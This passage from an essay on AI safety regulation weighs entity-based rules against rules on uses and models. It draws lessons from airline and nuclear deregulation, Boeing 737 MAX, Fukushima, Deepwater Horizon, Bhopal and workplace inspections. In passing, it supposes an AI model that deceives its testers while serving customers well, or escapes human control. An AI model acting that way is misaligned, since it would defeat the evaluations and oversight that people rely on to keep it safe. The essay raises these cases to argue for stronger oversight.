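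Weak rules on developers may do harm in ways these models omit. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post written out of concern about human extinction, MichaelDickens (2026) warns that requiring companies to publish and follow a safety framework may lead them to write toothless ones. Politicians may also decide that the existing rules are enough. MichaelDickens still considers weak rules modestly good, partly because they can reveal frightening incidents and give regulators information they would need later. It is unclear whether small rules lead to bigger ones. The best study MichaelDickens found, a 1983 review of research on whether people who agree to a small request then agree to a larger one, had mixed results.

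### Rules on uses, models and companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give a separate argument for regulating developers that does not depend on how firms share revenue. They point out that if a model develops dangerous properties, it will probably do so during training, but a rule on uses applies only once somebody uses the model. Such a rule also may not spare developers much, since customers who face high compliance costs may buy less AI.

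Their objection to rules triggered by a model's features is mostly practical. Laws commonly base the trigger on the computing power used in training, which can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. Companies could exploit these counting rules to stay just under the threshold.

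Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. This would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which the state laws regulate lightly. It would also let a regulator examine conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by employees. A spending threshold could still miss a company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous system, so it works best while frontier AI remains expensive.

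Regulating only a few large companies does not address other problems. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that such laws may be necessary but call for a new agency that would also deal with competition and data protection. This is a good objection to having only such laws, but a much weaker one to using them against catastrophic accidents, which depend heavily on what those few companies do.

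### Whether the models apply to catastrophes

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller, more regular errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Laufer and colleagues combine all harms into a single measure of safety, which is a poor fit for catastrophes. Their model assumes that customers pay for each unit of safety, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers. If customers pay nothing for a certain kind of safety and firms therefore supply none, a weak rule cannot backfire, because there is no safety for it to displace.

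This is reassuring only if the work that prevents catastrophes is separate from the work that improves products, and some work probably does both. Training a model to follow its instructions reliably, for example, makes it more useful to a hospital and may also make it less likely to escape human control. A developer that cut this work because its customers had to meet a safety floor could weaken protection against catastrophes as well as ordinary failures.

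The damage could be worse than the model suggests, because in the model an adapting firm can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. A company that builds a medical chatbot can add warnings and test its answers, but it probably cannot repair an AI that has learned to deceive its testers. If the developer's work is the only protection against catastrophe, the product floor of 0.8 removes all of it. Even the floor of 1.2, which makes the product safer by the model's measure, cuts the developer's contribution from 0.50 to about 0.10.

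An accident during training or internal use would happen before any adapting firm was involved, so no rule on products could require anyone to prevent it. These formal models also include only one developer, so they leave out the race between developers, and they assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor. For catastrophic accidents, the formal result is therefore weaker evidence for regulating developers than the simpler point that only developers control an AI model before its release.

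## Accidents after price and entry controls were lifted: airlines and nuclear power

The formal models of AI races and safety floors rest on assumptions about how companies treat safety when they compete. Airlines and American nuclear plants provide some evidence. Governments exposed both industries to competition but kept their safety rules, and economists have compared their safety records before and after. Neither record got worse overall, and the nuclear plants' record may have improved.

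### Airline accidents before and after 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act lifted controls on fares and routes in 1978, and the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 that year to 148 in 1985. Critics worried that the new airlines were too inexperienced to be safe.

Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, count 387 accidents and 1,955 deaths in the eleven years through 1978, and 237 accidents and 1,139 deaths in the next eleven. Because airlines flew much more in the second period, the accident rate fell further than the count, dropping 46 percent from 6.5 per million departures to 3.5. Using different years and airlines, Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report a drop of 36 percent for large jet airlines, and Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports 54 percent.

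Flying had been getting safer for decades, however. Rose, an economist, fitted a trend to accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and found that the rates after 1978 stayed close to it. In one of the models in *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), the accident rate falls by about 7 percent a year. At that pace it would fall by 54 percent in eleven years, the time between the midpoints of Bylow and Savage's two periods. This is a rough check because the samples differ, but the earlier trend could account for the whole improvement. The accident rates therefore don't suggest that deregulation made flying more dangerous, and there is little reason to think from them that it made flying safer.

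If airlines had skimped on maintenance after deregulation, equipment failure should have caused a growing share of accidents. Instead, according to research that Rose reviews, accidents from equipment failure fell by 71 percent, more than accidents in general. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation but that the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the maintenance that airlines cut probably did little for safety.

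Passengers on quiet routes may have been worse off. The Act ended a system in which busy routes subsidized quiet ones, and small commuter airlines replaced jet service in many towns. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 deaths per million passengers boarding, compared with 0.38 on the large jet airlines. The gap was smaller on the routes where commuter airlines replaced jet service, because the larger and safer commuter airlines usually took over and their flights made fewer stops. Rose reports an estimate of 0.87 deaths per million trips for these airlines and 0.60 for the jet service they replaced.

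Commuter airlines also show that stricter safety rules can reduce accidents. In 1978, the year of the Act, the FAA, which regulates aviation safety, raised its requirements for commuter pilots, crew training and maintenance. The death rate on commuter airlines then fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer accidents from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, which the new rules addressed. This part of the industry had seemed most likely to suffer from economic deregulation, but it got safer while its safety regulation became stricter. Its record in these years is therefore partly a success for safety rules, and not simply evidence for deregulation in general.

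Cheaper flights may have prevented more road deaths than airline crashes caused. Bylow and Savage estimate that deregulation reduced fares by 8.6 percent and long-distance driving by 2.2 percent, preventing 200 to 300 road deaths a year. An earlier estimate of 1,700 a year depends on a shift from cars to planes that Rose considers implausibly large.

### Weak finances and thin inspection

Critics also feared that airlines short of money would skimp on safety. Rose tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, comparing each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. The model adjusts for flight length, experience, foreign routes and flying in Alaska.

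A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, though this estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to exist just because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

In that comparison, a fall of 10 percentage points in the margin was associated with roughly 30 percent more accidents at small airlines and 20 percent more at medium-sized ones. There was no clear effect at the largest airlines. Rose suggests that these airlines may have had easier access to money, or that the FAA may have watched them more closely.

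Rose says the finding is not an argument for or against economic deregulation, since that would depend on how deregulation changed profits and whether the earlier level of safety was right. The finding is still good evidence that the critics had identified a real danger, even though overall accident rates kept falling. Rose suggests directing extra inspections to the smaller airlines.

Moses and Savage report that the FAA had 4 inspectors for each airline in 1978 and only 1.5 in 1985. Inspectors spent so much time certifying new airlines that, as the agency admitted, routine inspections were "mostly left undone". Official investigators partly blamed weak FAA oversight for the 1982 Air Florida crash in Washington and for several commuter crashes in 1985. Yet the national accident rate was not unusual in those years, and Moses and Savage doubt that anyone will ever know how close the country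 came to a higher one.

Moses and Savage blame the government for this, rather than deregulation itself. Congress and the Department of Transportation wanted more airlines and more flights but did not pay for enough inspectors, controllers and airports to handle them. They observe that governments that favor deregulation often favor spending cuts too, and that in this case the two aims conflicted.

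### What a crash costs the company

Accidents might have stayed rare because they are expensive for the companies involved. In a study of 62 fatal airline accidents between 1962 and 1985, cited in Rose's review, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the next trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Before deregulation, a crash had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost perhaps 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though this estimate is based on only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant.

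The largest stock-market penalty in the review followed a 1979 crash in Chicago that killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which had built the DC-10 that crashed, lost about 10 percent of its market value in four days and about another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. After another DC-10 crashed in 1989, the company's shares moved with the market. Investors in 1979 may therefore have been reacting mainly to what the regulator had done or might do next.

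These penalties look small, but they could be small whether or not concern for reputation keeps airlines careful. Passengers may ignore safety, in which case airlines have little to fear. Or airlines may fear losing their reputation so much that they are rarely careless, and passengers rightly treat most crashes as bad luck. Rose concludes that the studies don't show which explanation is right. They still weaken any confident claim that customers will discipline a careless AI developer, because most AI failures are far less visible than an airliner crash.

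### Reactors in competitive markets

Nuclear power is a stronger test because only about half of the industry changed. Before the late 1990s, American utilities were local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices to cover costs plus a fair return. Some states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities there transferred their reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. The old system continued elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, oversaw both groups of reactors.

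Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, used this split to study 103 reactors with a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if events at the transferred reactors fell from ten a year to six while those at the others fell from ten to eight, the estimated effect of the change of ownership would be the difference between the two falls, or two fewer events a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

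Meltdowns are too rare to study this way, so Hausman used five measures of less serious problems. One is the number of "initiating events", which are unplanned shutdowns or changes in a reactor's power. Another is "escalated enforcement", which means the NRC issued a formal notice, fine or order for a serious violation.

| Measure | Average per reactor per year | Change after transfer | Change for a given output |
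|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 0.86 | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | 0.07 | −46% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | 0.44 | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | 116 person-rems | −25% | −93% |
| Average exposure per worker | 0.15 rems | −18% | −69% |

The last column adjusts for the transferred reactors running more of the time, which gave them more chances to have an accident. Every estimate points toward better safety, but without this adjustment none is significant at the 5 percent level. After the adjustment, the estimates for initiating events and enforcement are significant. The radiation estimates are too imprecise to conclude much from.

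Hausman can rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent in initiating events and enforcement. The estimate for fires is less precise because the whole country had only about seven a year, so an increase of about a quarter remains possible. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), the published version of the study, also concludes that safety improved and that the extra electricity did not come at the expense of safety.

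Hausman's explanation is that competition made accidents more expensive for the owner. A nuclear plant cost 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant, so it earned a large profit when it was running and lost that profit when it shut down. Monopoly utilities could often charge their customers for replacement power, but the new owners could not, so they worked harder to keep their reactors running. One owner used the company jet to fly a specialist and equipment between reactors to fix a generator.

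The two groups of reactors already differed before the transfers, which is one reason for doubt. From 1996 to 1998 their safety measures were statistically similar, but the reactors that were later transferred ran at 70 percent of capacity and the others at 82 percent, largely because of long outages at a few plants. NRC enforcement against the transferred group was also increasing before the transfers. If those plants were going through a bad period, some might have recovered under their old owners.

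Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, raise a more direct challenge. They re-examined the evidence on initiating events, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found much smaller and less significant effects. The effect was consistently insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because most of the transfers had happened years earlier, and a lasting improvement in management should not depend on two years of data. Hausman (2019) replied in the same issue, in *Comment*.

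The dispute is about whether competition made the reactors safer, but neither study concludes that it made them more dangerous. Measured safety probably held steady and may have improved, while the plants produced considerably more power.

Neither study can show how much the NRC contributed, because the NRC regulated both groups. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a working paper on reactor licensing, comes closer by comparing reactors that received different amounts of regulatory scrutiny. Reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating license later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many adjustments. This correlation is evidence about safety regulation itself, although the reactors may have differed in other ways.

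### Rapid change inside the companies

As the reactor transfers got under way, the NRC asked a team led by Vicki Bier, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, how competition might affect nuclear safety. The resulting NRC report, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), draws on published research and interviews about American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power. Bier's team found that the airlines and railroads generally had better safety records after deregulation than before, but that all three industries had safety problems, often where companies had reorganized quickly.

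American railroads increased their yearly capital spending on track maintenance fivefold while cutting half their jobs. Many aspects of rail safety improved, especially those that depend on the condition of the track. But federal investigators named fatigue and inadequate staffing as factors in several major accidents. In Britain, nuclear companies cut staff and relied more on contractors. Regulators worried that the companies were losing people who knew the plants, so they added a new condition to reactor licenses. British nuclear and American rail regulators also began to require advance approval for mergers or staff cuts that could affect safety.

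Bier's team did not expect these good records to repeat automatically. Airline technology had long been improving, the railroads became more profitable, and the British government heavily subsidized its nuclear industry. British regulators had also hired more staff to prepare for the change. *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001) reports that the NRC's staff and budget, by contrast, had fallen by about 20 percent in seven years, a cut similar to the FAA's in the late 1970s.

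The report provides weaker evidence than Hausman's study about whether competition caused the problems. Its brief was to look for possible harm, it did no new statistical analysis, and it has no comparison group. It is useful because it identifies dangers that a yearly accident count can miss, such as the loss of experienced staff during a merger. An AI developer that rapidly reorganizes its safety team could lose experienced staff in the same way, whether or not the law has changed.

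### Small accidents as a guide to large ones

These studies mostly measure events that a company and its neighbors survive. Rose counts fatal and nonfatal accidents together because fatal ones are rare, averaging 0.165 per airline per year. This is reasonable because the same kinds of failure probably cause both, but the combined count would mislead if something made only the worst accidents more likely.

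New airlines may have had a higher risk of fatal accidents than established airlines, even though most studies found that their overall accident rates were no worse. From 1979 to 1985, new airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for established airlines. The difference could be chance because it comes from a few crashes. Only 3 of the 19 new jet airlines in one analysis had any passenger deaths. But someone who looked only at total accidents would not have known to check for a difference in fatal ones.

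Moses and Savage report that near collisions in the air per departure rose by 41 percent between 1980 and 1987, while accident rates were falling. Some of the rise may reflect more reporting, since pilots report these events voluntarily and news coverage may encourage them to do so. But traffic had also become concentrated at a few crowded airports, which could have made near collisions more common. The accident rate alone could not show whether airlines were becoming safer or operating with a smaller margin of safety.

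Hausman thinks the nuclear measures track the risk of disaster, because initiating events make up a large part of the known danger to a reactor's core from faults inside the plant. The measures would miss a danger that required its own maintenance to prevent, did not interrupt production and escaped the NRC's attention. Hausman gives used-fuel storage and site security as possible examples. An AI model that deceives its testers but works well for customers would be a similar danger. Its developer could have fewer outages and complaints every year while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

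### Applying the record to AI developers

The nuclear study is the best evidence here for trusting commercial incentives, because it suggests that a profit motive can support safety in a very dangerous industry, provided that a malfunction quickly costs the owner money. But Hausman (2014), in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, says this depends heavily on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict. An owner's liability for a nuclear disaster is limited, so profit alone gives the owner too little reason to prevent one. The regulator is even more important when a plant is close to retirement, because its owner has less future profit to protect.

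Unlike utilities before deregulation, AI developers already bear the cost of their own outages. Lifting their safety duties would therefore not repeat the reform that Hausman studied, and could remove the kind of oversight that made that reform work. The next section covers cases where such oversight was weak, including the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

Airlines competed fiercely after 1978 and their accident rate kept falling, so supporters of binding rules should also be more careful about blaming competition. To argue that an AI race is dangerous, they need to point to something more specific, such as a large prize for being first or a disaster that would hurt every company. An airline crash had little effect on demand for other airlines, so the industry is a poor test of a race in which one company's disaster would hurt them all.

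After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators realized that a disaster at any plant could close all of them, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors and spread good practice. This is encouraging for voluntary cooperation, but the founders were local monopolies that lost no customers by helping each other, whereas AI developers would be sharing their methods with direct competitors.

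Rose found that safety varied with profits mainly among smaller airlines. The state laws on frontier AI place their heavier duties only on developers with high revenue. If AI developers behave like airlines, the laws impose lighter duties on the companies most likely to cut safety work when money runs short. Regulators could use financial trouble as a reason to inspect a developer, whatever its size.

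A regulator also needs enough staff to do those inspections. The FAA fell behind on them while the number of large airlines more than doubled. If the state laws cover many more AI models in the future, as analysts expect, an office that can now review every developer's reports could fall behind too, even if the laws don't change.

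## Accidents where safety oversight was weak or left to the firms

Airlines and American nuclear plants kept their safety regulators when their markets opened to competition. In other industries, regulators handed their work to the companies they oversaw, shared those companies' aims, or lacked the staff to check on them. Official inquiries into several famous disasters trace how a specific gap in oversight let a fault through. These inquiries are poor evidence of how often such gaps lead to disaster, and a randomized study of workplace inspections is better evidence of what oversight achieves.

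### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on one sensor although the plane had two, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

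American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. The company was supposed to check familiar, low-risk parts, while FAA engineers checked anything new or critical to safety. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. These included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

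The committee's staff found several moments when the FAA could have learned about the danger:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
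- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives agreed.
- In 2015, a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS misfire. Boeing kept the design.
- In March 2016, Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and got it. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

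Much of this conduct broke no rules. Boeing was not required to share the simulator result, and its FAA representatives were often not required to tell the agency about concerns they had raised inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

Republicans on the House committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Senate Commerce Committee also criticized both Boeing and the FAA, in an investigation ordered by its Republican chairman. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the system did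 not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The report's main findings are therefore hard to dismiss as partisan.

Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, and in the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent. Airline mistakes also contributed. On the Indonesian plane's last flight before the crash, a third pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew which switches to use, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

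The specific failure of oversight was that the FAA let Boeing check a new, safety-critical function and relied on people with no clear duty to report problems with it, while Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus plane.

Delegation has worked better for a simpler job. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates that confirm a finished MAX or 787 is safe to operate. FAA (2026) reports that production quality looked similar whichever of them issued the certificates, so in July it returned all of the certification work to Boeing. But checking a finished aircraft against an approved design is much easier than judging whether a new design is safe, and an AI developer's internal safety team mostly has to make the harder judgment. Under the White House Accord, such a team reports its findings to the company's board, and the text does not require the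 team to tell the government about a danger that the board ignores.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Workers could not cool the reactors, and three melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

*The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), from an inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament, calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The main safety regulator, NISA, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

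NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could knock out all its electricity. NISA wrote no rule on the danger and gave TEPCO no specific instructions. It had told operators they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power because the probability was small, then asked them to write the justification for this decision.

Oversight of earthquake protection was similarly weak. New guidelines in 2006 required operators to recheck their plants. TEPCO's deadline was June 2009, but the company internally postponed it to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement but did not insist on it, and when the earthquake struck, TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three reactors that melted down.

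Since 1991, the authorities had also let operators choose their own measures against severe accidents. Some of the resulting emergency equipment was less robust than the equipment for normal operation, which had to meet binding standards. In 2010, when regulators began to favor binding rules for severe accidents, the operators lobbied to slow their adoption. They feared that new rules might require changes to existing reactors and strengthen lawsuits against them.

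Japan's reliance on voluntary plans is the most relevant part of this case for AI, because California also lets frontier developers write their own plans for catastrophic risks. Japan's experience suggests that such plans can be weakest against rare disasters, which a company can ignore for decades without losing money. California's law is better in one respect, because it makes developers publish their frameworks, while NISA told the public nothing about its doubts over the plant's tsunami defenses.

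After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States required its nuclear plants to adopt emergency measures. According to the inquiry, the accident might have been preventable if the regulator, NISA, had passed these on and TEPCO had adopted them. This is fairly convincing, because the US regulator had already shown that it could impose the measures.

Weak regulation left safety up to each company, and the owner of the Onagawa nuclear plant had been more careful than the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa was closer to the center of the earthquake and had the same regulator, but it stood on higher ground and its reactors shut down safely. Both companies were Japanese, so the chairman's preface, which traces the disaster to obedience and "groupism" in Japanese culture, is much less convincing.

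### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history.

The Minerals Management Service, a federal agency, regulated the safety of offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it. The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, as saying that this had led to "revenue trumping safety".

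The agency's funding stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research group. Graham called the regulators "consistently outmatched" and said they lacked the expertise to enforce their rules (KUNC, 2011).

On the day of the explosion, before leaving the well, the crew lowered the pressure inside it to test whether oil or gas would push in. The readings showed that the seal had failed, but the crew accepted a harmless explanation and carried on. Federal rules did not require this test or define a passing result. An agency with more expertise might have written such a rule, and a clear standard would have made the bad reading harder to dismiss.

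Still, the companies made the fatal decisions. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. The conflict over revenue helps explain why the agency had few experts and limited rules, but it doesn't show that an official let this well go ahead to collect royalties.

After the spill, the government separated safety regulation from revenue collection. Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, told reporters that the first reorganization did not go far enough, because every division still reported to the same senior official. Separation also does not give a regulator the expertise it lacks, which takes money and competitive salaries to build.

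The Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an injury that cost a worker time off, a common measure of safety, and managers from BP and Transocean were aboard on the day of the explosion partly to celebrate that record. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling distinguishes occupational safety, which protects individual workers from harm, from process safety, which controls the dangers of the operation itself. A low injury rate therefore doesn't show that a company is good at preventing explosions.

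### Bhopal and the rules that followed

On the night of December 2, 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Early official death counts were below 4,000, and some later estimates exceed 15,000. Water had entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and set off a reaction that forced the gas out.

Several protections should have limited the leak. The company had switched off the refrigeration that kept the tank cool. The tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment meant to neutralize it could not handle the volume. Earlier leaks at the plant, including one that killed a worker, had given the authorities warning. But the state had few factory inspectors and let the plant keep operating beside crowded neighborhoods.

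Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee, while others blamed careless pipe cleaning. Regardless of how the water got in, a capable inspector could have found that the refrigeration was off and the tower disconnected.

American and European law became stricter after Bhopal. In 1986, Congress required plants to tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they held. In 1990, it ordered two agencies to write accident-prevention rules, which took effect during the 1990s. Plants had to identify their hazards, maintain critical equipment, train their workers and plan for emergencies. Europe already had the Seveso Directive of 1982, a response to a dioxin release near the Italian town of Seveso. European governments tightened it after Bhopal, and a 1996 version required companies to have a safety management system and governments to consider the distance between new homes and dangerous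 plants.

The 1990 American law also created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but writes no rules and issues no fines. According to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), the EPA and the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, mostly look for violations, while the board looks for root causes, including ones that no rule covers, such as fatigue or a change of management.

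A 2008 explosion at a Bayer plant in Institute, West Virginia, could have become another Bhopal. The explosion killed two workers, but a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, stayed intact. The plant had once belonged to Union Carbide. Bayer gave up the chemical there in 2011, after an investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board and a lawsuit by residents. American rules had not prevented the explosion, but the board's independent investigation drew attention to the much larger danger from the tank.

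It is hard to tell how many accidents the chemical rules have prevented. Reportable accidents in the United States fell by almost half between 2014 and 2023, but there is no similar group of unregulated plants for comparison. The European Union also lacks such a group because the Seveso Directive applies throughout it. Researchers could compare plants just above and below the quantity of chemicals that triggers a rule, but some companies keep their stocks low to avoid the rule, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Smaller stocks can also make a plant safer, and this comparison would miss that benefit of the rule.

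### Why a list of disasters misleads

Suppose a country has 1,000 dangerous plants, 800 with lax oversight and 200 with strict oversight, and one in every hundred plants in each group has a disaster. Investigators will find lax oversight at eight of the ten plants that had disasters, although it made no difference. To detect an effect, they would need the accident rates of both groups, which an inquiry into a single disaster does not provide.

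Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators start with a known failure and search for the warnings that preceded it. Most large organizations have ignored some warnings, postponed some repairs and upset some engineers, but investigators do not collect 600,000 pages of records about an airliner that has not crashed. The House committee's staff examined only Boeing's delegated certification program, although four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Without an equally close look at the other companies, it is hard to know which of Boeing's habits were unusual.

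Inquiries also tend to emphasize problems a government can fix, such as how a regulator is organized, over mistakes it cannot easily prevent, such as an engineer misreading a gauge.

A different choice of disasters would make regulation look less important. In 1975, the United States split its nuclear safety regulator, the NRC, from the agency that promoted nuclear power, a reform Japan still lacked in 2011. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticized the NRC for concentrating on equipment and neglecting the people who ran it. The commission also warned that rules can become so numerous and complex that they harm safety, because companies focus on compliance instead of the danger itself.

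The value of oversight can also be underestimated, because a disaster that an inspector prevents leads to no inquiry and no headlines. The inquiries are still good evidence of how weak oversight can let a danger through, but they cannot show how much the risk would fall if oversight improved.

### What happened when inspectors came at random

Inspectors usually go where there have been accidents or complaints, so the workplaces they inspect are more dangerous to begin with, and simply comparing them with uninspected workplaces would make inspections look harmful. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by randomly choosing some of the workplaces it inspected in hazardous industries.

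Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared changes over time at 409 randomly inspected workplaces with changes at 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9 percent and the cost of compensating injured workers by 26 percent, as Levine (2012) told Congress.

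The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but the result is still evidence against the claim that enforcement seriously damages ordinary businesses.

A lawyer for employers quoted in *The evidence is in* was unimpressed by the finding that enforcement reduces injuries. He said that enforcement is supposed to do that, and that the bigger story would be if it did not. That is a fair comment, but he does not dispute the finding. The study is good evidence that more workers are injured when safety rules are not enforced.

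The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal program, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The program sent inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. The team estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of about 9 percent. A similar result from a different program makes it less likely that the California finding was due to chance.

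These studies mostly concern occupational safety, so the 9 percent figure should not be applied to explosions or meltdowns, much less to AI. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard but may have no reliable way to tell that an AI model is dangerous. The inspections also enforced existing rules, so the studies do not show whether adding a new rule would help. They do show that a visit from an official with the power to impose fines can change what a company does, even when the company already has reasons to avoid injuries.

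### Self-policing after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, and then a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, partly to spread such lessons. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies. INPO grades the plants and shares the results privately with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's own insurer also charges more for plants with poor grades. Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors became far less common over the two decades after INPO was founded.

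The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best example of an industry policing itself on catastrophic risk. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also introduced many new rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the effect of those rules.

The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO depended on the regulator. According to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, INPO's inspectors criticized the plant's management for years, but the company made no serious changes until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the board, and the company's top executives left.

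After Bhopal, the chemical industry's trade association created a less demanding program called Responsible Care, which for years had no outside inspections and no real penalties. King and Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership substantially reduced accidents. One possible explanation is that an accident damages the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, self-policing works best on dangers that already cost the company money and may do little about harm to outsiders.

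An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could help frontier developers share test results and warn one another about faults. But these developers compete directly, unlike INPO's founders, and the United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI that could step in when a developer ignores its peers. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended an industry safety body for offshore drilling, but to supplement a stronger government regulator, not replace it.

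### American safety rules since 2025

The United States is now loosening several of the rules that followed these disasters. The most important change for chemical plants is the EPA's proposal, described earlier, to cut back its 2024 chemical-accident rule. The Chemical Safety Board warned that the cuts would be "a significant step backwards".

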